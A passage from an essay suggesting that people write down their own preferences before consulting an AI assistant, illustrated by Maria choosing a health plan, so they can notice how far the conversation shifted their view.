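Finally, people could write down their own view before they see the agent's. Doing so may have helped some participants in Anthropic's farming trial. An employer could require this for important decisions, and an assistant could ask Maria which plan she favours before it recommends one.

The drawback is mostly the time it takes. An analyst who spends five minutes on each of twelve decisions a week loses an hour, and much of the agent's appeal is that it saves time. Many people also ask the agent because they have no view yet. If pressed for one, they may guess and then defend the guess out of pride. It makes sense for them to record what matters to them instead. Maria may not know which of forty plans she prefers, but she can write down that she wants her doctor included and would pay up to ten euros a month more for better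 hospital cover.

Unlike a label, such a note lets a person notice a hidden effect on herself. If Maria wrote in the morning that hospital cover hardly mattered to her but had paid extra for it by evening, she can ask what changed her mind. It may have been a good argument. The note also shows how much the conversation changed her view, so she should be able to keep it where the company that runs the assistant can't read it.
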